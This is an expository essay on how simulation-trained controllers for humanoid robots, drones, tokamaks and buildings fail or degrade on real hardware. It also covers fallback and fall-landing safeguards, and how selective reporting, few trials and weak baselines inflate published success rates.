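At Beijing's first humanoid half-marathon, in April 2025, only 4 of 21 robots finished within the four-hour limit, according to Fortune's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025). One robot's head fell off, and another collapsed and broke into pieces. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports six finishers in total.

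More than 100 robots took part in 2026, and the winner finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, compared with 2 hours and 40 minutes the year before. The radio station WYSU (2026) reports that one robot fell at the start line and another bumped into a barrier. These reports do not explain the falls or describe how the teams trained their controllers. A detached head suggests a mechanical fault, so it would be wrong to count every breakdown as a controller failure.

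One race fall has a better-documented cause. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 that ran the 100, 400 and 1,500 metres at the World Humanoid Robot Games 2026. Its running controller came from reinforcement learning guided by human motion, and separate software found the lane in camera images. The robot fell in a semifinal after a lane-detection error. So the first fault was in perception, although a running controller that handled the resulting steering better might have kept the robot upright.

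### Raising a fault step by step

The clearest way to distinguish gradual degradation from abrupt failure is to increase one fault in small steps on the real machine and measure performance at each step. Sandha's car test did this with latency, but it used only three levels and a pass-or-fail score.

Chen's experiments with the palm-sized Crazyflie drone are more informative because they measured tracking error, although they increased flight speed rather than the severity of a fault. With a penalty on changes in command, the error grew gradually as the drone flew faster. With a penalty on snap, the drone flew accurately at the lowest speed but failed at the next, a failure that would have been hard to predict from its accuracy at the lowest speed.

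The type of mismatch matters as well as its size. In the same drone, a 30% error in simulated thrust only made tracking less accurate, but a 30% error in mass made the drone fail.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniXtreme*, added safeguards to training one at a time and tested each version on a G1. They began with a controller trained to imitate specialised controllers for individual motions, then trained a second network to correct its commands. The first safeguard gave the simulated motors realistic friction and torque limits that fall as speed increases. The second widened the randomization.

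The third concerned braking. When a knee absorbs a landing, its motor works as a generator, and its mechanical power P = τω becomes negative. Too much braking power can trip the robot's electrical protection. The team therefore added this penalty to training:

Σ_j [ max(−P_j − P_0, 0) / K ]²

P_j is the power at joint j, P_0 is the braking power allowed without a penalty, and K is a scaling constant. In practice, the team applied the penalty to the knees.

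| Motion | No safeguards | Motor limits | Motor limits and wider randomization | All three safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Unstable | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Breakdancing | Unstable | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| Acrobatics | Failed consistently | Unstable | Tripped power protection | Stable |

In acrobatics, hard landings seem to have become the main cause of failure once the robot could control the motion well enough. The table gives only broad labels, without success rates, and because the order was fixed, it doesn't show what the braking penalty would have achieved alone. In a separate count, the final controller succeeded in 143 of 157 attempts at 24 motions.

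Protection can also turn gradual heating into a sudden stop. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two controllers on a four-legged robot with wheels at a steady 1 metre per second. With the manufacturer's controller, the hottest motor reached 84 °C after 34 minutes and the robot stopped. With the paper's learned controller, the temperature levelled off at around 60 °C and the robot avoided the sudden stop. The racing team also had to plan around heat, which limited its G1's pace in every event.

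### Learned control of tokamak plasmas

Simulation-trained controllers can work on fast, unstable plants such as tokamaks. On TCV, Degrave and colleagues used a single network to command 19 magnetic coils, replacing several conventional control loops. Each experiment began under conventional control and switched to the network at a preset time, not in response to a detected fault. The conventional phase let the network start from a state like those in its training.

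The team added measured delays, sensor noise and voltage offsets to the simulator and varied the plasma's properties. Training episodes ended with a large penalty if the plasma entered a region where the simulator was unreliable or exceeded an operating limit, so the network learned to avoid those regions. The team also penalised coil currents near zero, because a hardware fault could make a coil's power supply stick at zero current when the current changed direction. The network learned to raise the voltage when the current crossed zero.

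The network controlled the boundary of the highly stretched plasma with a typical error of 1.6 centimetres, without any retuning on the machine. When the team specified only a position and current, the network produced a rounder plasma with no vertical instability, so losing control would be less abrupt.

In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues took a more cautious approach on a tokamak in San Diego. Their network took over partway through a plasma discharge, while a conventional 20 kHz loop at first continued to control vertical position. In one discharge, they turned this loop off after three seconds, and control quality didn't change. The loop was apparently unnecessary for that plasma, though other discharges might need it.

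The team also tested a network under continuous heating of 7.5 megawatts, although the reference discharge for its training had only short bursts of 2 megawatts. The plasma's shape moved further from its target, but the extra error disappeared when the heating stopped. The controller degraded gracefully even though the plasma is unstable, which shows that leaving the training conditions does not always cause an immediate loss of control.

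Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, let a learned controller run for a set period before the conventional controller took over again. In seven discharges, they compared the last 100 milliseconds under the conventional controller with the first 100 under the learned one. Both typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 millimetres, and the learned controller used less voltage in all seven. The conventional controller always ran first, so changes in the plasma could explain part of the difference.

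In one of these discharges, the learned controller stayed on while the plasma current fell, which changed the system it was controlling. The plasma began to drift and its oscillations grew. The test period ended too early to show whether the controller would have lost control completely. The plasma moved much further after the conventional controller resumed, but Xing and colleagues do not attribute this to the learned controller. The falling current, the conventional controller, or the state of the plasma at the handover could each have contributed. Running a similar discharge under conventional control throughout would help separate these explanations.

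Conventional controllers on the same machine also fail abruptly. In an earlier campaign, 95 of 251 discharges ended in a disruption (a sudden loss of the plasma), and uncontrolled vertical movement accounted for 77% of these disruptions.

### Fallback controllers

The simplest protection is a limit on the learned controller's commands. This can prevent damage to motors, but it reduces the range of states from which the machine can recover. With a maximum push of 1 metre per second squared, the falling machine in the control theory section could recover from rest at a lean of up to 11 centimetres. If a safety limit halved that maximum, the machine could recover from a lean of up to only 5.6 centimetres.

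A more flexible design adds a monitor that switches to a simpler fallback controller when something goes wrong. The monitor must act while the fallback can still recover. If detection and switching take 0.2 seconds on the same machine, and the fallback can use the full push, then z = x + ẋ/3, which combines lean and speed, must stay below 11 centimetres.

If the learned controller stops pushing, z grows by a factor of 1.8 during the delay, so the monitor must detect the problem before z passes 6.1 centimetres. If the controller instead pushes at full force in the wrong direction, the limit is only 1.1 centimetres. Normal movements might often exceed that limit, causing false alarms. Buildings allow far more time to respond. When the safety rule at FLEXLAB acted an hour late, a room became too warm but nothing broke.

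Frey and colleagues point out that safe states are hard to define for legged robots because the dynamics are complex and sensors measure only part of the robot's state. A monitor that shares the controller's sensors may also miss a fault in those sensors.

When a biped can no longer recover, controlling how it lands can still reduce the damage. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to predict when a G1's fall was unavoidable and another to control the landing. From earlier hardware experiments, they identified six main causes of falls: sensor errors, outside forces, slipping, tripping, delays, and differences between the robot and its model. They reproduced these in simulation and combined up to three at a time, because real falls usually had several causes.

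To train the predictor, the team labelled the first two-thirds of the time before impact as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling. They left out the period in between, when even an observer with full information might not know whether the robot could recover. With the last 0.2 seconds labelled as falling, leaving out this period more than doubled the warning time compared with labelling everything earlier as safe. It also cut false alarms from 0.35% to 0.06% of stable readings.

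| Final period labelled as falling | Average warning before impact | False alarms, as a share of stable readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.29 s | 0.04% |
| 0.2 s | 0.41 s | 0.06% |
| 0.4 s | 0.70 s | 0.16% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.06% could be a problem. At 50 readings a second, evenly spread errors would cause a false alarm every 33 seconds, and each could make a robot that was still walking drop to the ground. The rate should be lower in ordinary walking, because the simulated walks contained many disturbances and errors probably come in clusters. On the real robot, gentle pushes caused no false alarms.

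The landing network learned to protect the head and hands by turning the body and bracing with the arms. The table compares it with three simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls. In damping, the motors resist movement without holding a position.

| Response | Peak joint torque (N m) | Peak contact force (N) | Contact with head, hands or other protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking controller | 613 | 4,036 | 99% |
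| Hold a standing pose | 402 | 3,132 | 82% |
| Damping | 304 | 3,138 | 56% |
| Trained landing | 132 | 1,279 | 0.7% |

Leaving the walking controller on was the worst choice, but cutting power may not be much better. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compares four other responses for the G1, and setting every motor's torque to zero gave the highest accelerations and joint forces. An emergency stop that is safe for a robot arm on a bench can therefore damage a biped.

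The hardware evidence for trained landing is more modest. Meng and colleagues measured a peak impulse, or force multiplied by time, of 286 newton-seconds, 22% less than with damping. The corresponding reduction in simulation was 18%, though over a different time span. The team highlights a 68% reduction in contact force, but that figure comes from simulation and is relative to leaving the walking controller on.

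The predictor needed retraining for a walking controller with a different gait, but the landing network worked without changes. Both are reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground. On stairs, where falls often do the most damage, the robot would need cameras to find a safe way to land.

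## What the published record leaves out

If a robot falls over in a controller's first hardware test, the failure may never appear in a paper. The developers may fix the controller, drop it or publish only its simulated scores. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a survey of multi-robot systems, argues that pressure to report only successes leads to survivorship bias, in which people judge a field by the attempts that succeeded. This is plausible, but the survey does not count unpublished failures. Doing so would require a list of every trial that research teams began, and no such list exists. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from counts of hardware tests, what papers say about those tests, and calculations of how much common shortcuts can raise a score.

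### How many studies reach hardware

| Review | Studies covered | Share with a hardware test |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Hong (2020) | 77 on RL for building control | 11% |
| Khabbazi and colleagues | 2,892 on RL or MPC for heating and cooling | 4% |
| Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* | 113 on learned control of robot hands | 79% |

The 11% and 4% shares have different denominators because Khabbazi and colleagues searched more widely and included MPC, so the fall doesn't mean that building tests became rarer. They found 14 papers that tested RL in a real building or laboratory room, and all of those controllers had trained in a simulator first.

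Controllers for robot hands are tested on hardware far more often than building controllers, probably because a laboratory can buy a hand and run it the same day. A building test needs the owner's permission and weeks of suitable weather. Khabbazi and colleagues attribute the small number of field tests to such obstacles. A missing hardware test is therefore weak evidence of an unreported failure, but it leaves the gap between simulated and real performance unknown for most published building controllers.

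### What papers say about their trials

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, complain that papers often give a success rate with little or no information about the number of trials, the starting conditions or the definition of success. They also find few descriptions of how robots failed. They give no count to support this, but later reviews do:

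- Of the 89 robot-hand papers with hardware tests, 19 never say how many trials they ran. Where Abuelsamen could find a number per condition, the most common was 10.
- Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, checked 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Most used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals.
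- Only 9% of the building papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed gave confidence intervals for their savings.

Abuelsamen may have missed some trial counts, so reporting could be slightly better than these figures suggest. Arkhangelskiy's sample is small, and his paper promotes an alternative way of testing.

Suppose a controller succeeds in all ten of its trials. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is p¹⁰. The standard exact 95% interval contains every rate for which that probability is at least 2.5%, so its lower end is

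p = 0.025^(1/10) = 0.69

A controller that succeeds in all ten of its trials could still have a true failure rate of about 30%. Twenty successes in twenty trials raise the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate only to 83%. The uncertainty is greater for success rates near 50%, where *RoboLab* (2026) gives a margin of about 30 percentage points either way over ten trials and about 10 points over 100. OpenAI's robot hand completed two full scrambles in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

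Comparing two controllers takes more trials. A team needs about 350 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 60% and 70%. *Physical AI* adds that robot trials may not be independent, because they share an operator, a setup or a warm motor. In that case, even these calculations are too optimistic.

Confidence intervals usually leave out variation between training runs. In *Mulligan* (2026), each controller tested on a real robot comes from one training run, and the paper states that its intervals describe only the variation between trials. *NoTVLA* (2025) omits intervals from its tables to save space, but cautions that those for its 20-trial hardware results would be wide.

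Reporting has improved a little. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) gives an interval for every set of 30 trials, and *DreamAvoid* (2026) gives one for every set of 40. About two thirds of the robot-hand papers since 2025 state a trial count, up from three fifths before, though the number of trials has not grown.

### How failures drop out of a result

Some teams use a second simulator in place of hardware. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) trained controllers in a simple building simulation and tested them in a more detailed one, which it called a "surrogate for the real world". The reward fell by only 3.1% for the method that transferred best. This is evidence that the controller can cope with more detailed physics, but a simulation may still lack the open doors and lost commands that caused trouble in real buildings. A second simulator can also rank controllers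 in the wrong order, as one did for the six-legged Saturn Lite.

A simulator trained on data that omits failures can also overestimate how well controllers work. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a neural network that generates video of how a surgical robot would respond to a controller. Controllers succeeded about 14 percentage points more often in these videos than on the real robot. The overestimate was markedly larger when the network had trained without recordings of failed attempts. This is one of the few direct measurements of the harm caused by omitting failures.

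Choosing the best of several controllers raises the reported score even if every trial is genuine. Suppose each controller truly succeeds 60% of the time and gets ten trials. One controller scores 8 or more with probability

45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² + 10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹⁰ = 0.167

With five such controllers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.167)⁵, or 60%.

| Controllers tested | Chance that the best scores 8 or more | Average score of the best |
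|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 6.0 |
| 5 | 60% | 7.7 |
| 10 | 84% | 8.3 |

Suppose five controllers each succeed 60% of the time, and each is tested in ten trials. A paper that reports only the best result would, on average, claim a 77% success rate. Testing the winner in ten new trials would remove this bias, because it would succeed in six of them on average. If each controller had 100 trials instead of ten, the best result would average about 66%. Simulation optimisation bias arises in the same way, except that simulator error, rather than luck, inflates the best score.

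Selection is harder to avoid when training is unreliable, as it was at FLEXLAB. Touzani's team disclosed that training had failed with some random seeds. Without that disclosure, readers would not have known that retraining might fail.

Discarding trials has a similar effect. If a controller succeeds in six of ten trials and the team drops two failures as unfair, the rate rises from 60% to 75%. Some exclusions are legitimate. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) reports 420 blind trials and discloses that the team dropped five other groups because it could not reliably recreate their starting layouts. The team dropped these groups before scoring them, so the results could not influence the decision.

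Stopping a comparison when the results look favourable can produce a false winner, even if no trials are removed. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulated 200,000 comparisons between equally good controllers, with an ordinary significance test after every 100 episodes. A tester who stopped as soon as the test favoured the new controller wrongly declared it better in 16% of comparisons, about three times the intended error rate.

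A video of a success shows only that the robot succeeded once. A controller that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of producing at least one success to film in 20 attempts. Companies have little obligation to publish more than the video. Abuelsamen notes that the robot maker Figure gave no success rate or trial count for any task when it presented Helix, its system for controlling a humanoid's whole upper body. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether Helix works well or badly.

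### Signs of inflated savings in buildings

Bias is easier to look for in building studies, because Khabbazi and colleagues compared the savings reported from different kinds of test. They consider 71% of the field demonstrations potentially unreliable, and studies with weaker designs tended to report larger savings. The averages below give longer tests more weight.

| Savings compared | Weaker design | Stronger design |
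|---|---|---|
| Energy, commercial buildings | 27% when controlling part of the building | 13% when controlling all of it |
| Cost, residential buildings | 57% in tests shorter than a week | 22% in longer tests |

The difference in the first row is statistically significant, but the researchers did not report a test for the second. Both differences can be explained without selective publication. When a controller is tested in only part of a building, heat from rooms it doesn't control can make its results look better, as Khabbazi and Kircher showed. A short winter test can also end with the walls and floors colder than they began, so the next controller has to use energy to warm them up again.

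Studies that compared a real controller with a simulated baseline also reported larger savings, though there were too few for a reliable statistical test. Khabbazi and colleagues point out that researchers tune these simulations by hand and are under pressure to publish impressive results. They warn that a researcher could unconsciously settle on settings that make the baseline look wasteful, though they don't accuse anyone of manipulation.

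The baseline measured on real hardware can also be too weak. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) warns that a new controller may get credit for repairs made during its installation, such as freeing a stuck damper or replacing a clogged filter. The remedy is to make the repairs first and then measure the old controller again.

After excluding tests with weaker designs or incomplete reporting, Khabbazi and colleagues had 53 of 206 tests left. Energy savings in these tests ranged from −0.4% to 60.4%, so the worst controller used only 0.4% more energy than its baseline. It is suspicious that none did worse, given how difficult the technology is. Unpublished failures would explain this, but so would a habit of fixing bad controllers before the measured test begins, or controllers that really are better than old thermostats and schedules. The range alone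 isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Only 13 of the 104 papers report what it cost to install, run or maintain the new controller, or discuss the related difficulties. A controller that cuts energy bills by 13% may still cost more than it saves if an engineer has to keep repairing its data connections.

### Failures that researchers do publish

The published record contains many failures, but most are failures of the method that a paper improves on. Hwangbo's and Tan's teams, for example, reported that robots fell when their controllers had trained in unimproved simulators. These falls made the teams' remedies look good, so the teams had good reason to report them. Failures without a remedy, such as the Digit humanoid's falls when walking backwards, are probably much less likely to be published.

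Some teams do publish unfavorable results, as Mulayim and colleagues did with their RL controller in Indiana. The Toyota Research Institute went further in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which tests general-purpose controllers trained mainly on real demonstrations. Additional training on a single task usually helped these controllers. In one simulated task, however, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts, and a controller trained only on that task did better. The team also disclosed a data-processing error it found after finishing the evaluation.

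In two tasks from the same study, every controller succeeded more often on the real robot than in simulation. For one of them, turning a mug upright, the simulator's time limit had probably cut off attempts that would have succeeded. Abuelsamen cites a test with an even larger gap, in which a controller succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 real ones. Researchers who drop a controller after a poor simulated score would never discover such a case, so the published record can leave out successes too.

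There are also fair reasons to leave failures out. *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (2017) acknowledges that space is scarce and that not every negative result is interesting. A robot that stops because of a loose cable usually teaches nothing about the training method. Deciding which faults to ignore is difficult, though, because a controller can break its own hardware. A team that excludes every trial ending with an overheated motor may exclude failures caused by the controller's jerky commands. Readers can judge the exclusions for themselves if a paper counts all the trials and lists the excluded ones separately.

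According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), researchers once had a rational excuse for not publishing failures, since finding someone else's failure took more effort than repeating it. Language models have made the search much easier. The excuse was always weaker for robots, where repeating a failure can take weeks and break a machine. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing negative results in machine learning, mentions two places that accept them, a workshop at a leading conference and an online journal for language research, but considers them exceptions.

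### Remedies and their measured effects

In a blind evaluation, the operator doesn't know which controller is running. In the procedure from *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), software gives the controllers false names and shuffles all their trials into one queue, so the operator can't favour one controller when placing objects or judging borderline attempts. Judgments of borderline attempts vary. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a robot that poured ice into a sink and then tipped the cup over on the table. Two of the three researchers watching called it a failure, and the third called it a success. The anecdote supports writing the success criteria beforehand, but it doesn't show how much blinding would change measured success rates.

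Testing controllers in the same session helps prevent changes in the laboratory from distorting the comparison. One of Kress-Gazit's shirt-folding controllers succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting positions. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight attempts from the same positions. A team that had tested its new controller before the reorganisation and its old one afterwards would have reported a large improvement that was due to the change in the room. Alternating between controllers during testing removes most of this risk.

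Shared robots let outsiders repeat a test on the same equipment. Arkhangelskiy runs a public station where a robot arm moves objects between bins, and publishes video and sensor data from every attempt. His main measure is the probability of finishing an operation within time t:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

If the robot loses an object for good, T is infinite, so the failure keeps the curve below 100%. An average over successful attempts would omit it. Comparing whole curves also uses more information than counting successes. This comparison distinguished one pair of controllers with 25 trials per object, while Arkhangelskiy estimates that a success-rate test would need 600 to 1,500 pairs of trials to detect a five-point difference. But the test shows only that two curves differ. If they cross, one controller may be faster and the other more reliable.

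Shared evaluations still need enough trials. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) compared two mobile robots, Spot and Stretch, at opening doors and drawers. Spot did better at both tasks in the full results, but Stretch did better in some small subsets of the drawer trials. RoboArena, a seven-institution network reviewed by Abuelsamen, has run thousands of blind trials but reports no confidence intervals.

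Preregistration means publishing the success criteria, the number of trials and the rules for excluding any before the trials begin. It would also create the missing list of trials that began but never led to a paper. It is still rare in robotics. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) provides a small example, with six dated predictions about an analysis of robot data, each given a probability. Five held, and the paper lists the sixth as failed. Because the analysis used recordings, it avoided the broken parts and changing conditions that can disrupt a plan for hardware trials.

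A plan can still allow a team to stop early. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a test in which the evaluator fixes the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance, then checks the results as they arrive. In the simulations from *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, two tests of this general kind cut false wins from 16% to below 1%. The better one detected a true eight-point improvement 86% of the time, after an average of 700 episodes. Running that many is practical in simulation but slow on a robot. Abuelsamen cites a study in which scoring partial progress reduced the number of hardware trials by about 45%.

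Failure logs record what went wrong in each trial, which success rates leave out. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two controllers that placed an energy bar on a tray and succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts. According to the log, one controller's failures usually came from not grasping or holding the bar, while the other picked it up every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place or moved away from the tray. The two would therefore need different fixes. Recorded commands would also have helped explain why the H1 robots thrashed, since outsiders had only video.

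Released code can supply details that a paper omits, but it sometimes contradicts the paper. Abuelsamen compared papers on robot hands with their code and found that 8 of 63 readable releases contained a different value or reward term from the one in print. In one of these, the block-turning study by Handa's team, the penalty on command changes is 0.25 in the paper and 0.2 in the code. Such a mismatch doesn't make the results wrong, since the team may have changed the code later, but anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which value produced them.

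Better evidence takes a lot of time and labour to collect. Under the protocol that Abuelsamen proposes, comparing two controllers on three tasks takes 942 real trials, or about 16 hours at one a minute, not counting repairs. Nobody has yet run this protocol on a robot hand. Automation could reduce the labour. One system for simpler grippers completed about 850 trials in 24 hours and needed human help only three times. A hand with tendons that snap would probably need more help, and some experiments are too slow to repeat. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) recommends that researchers who cannot run enough trials explain why.
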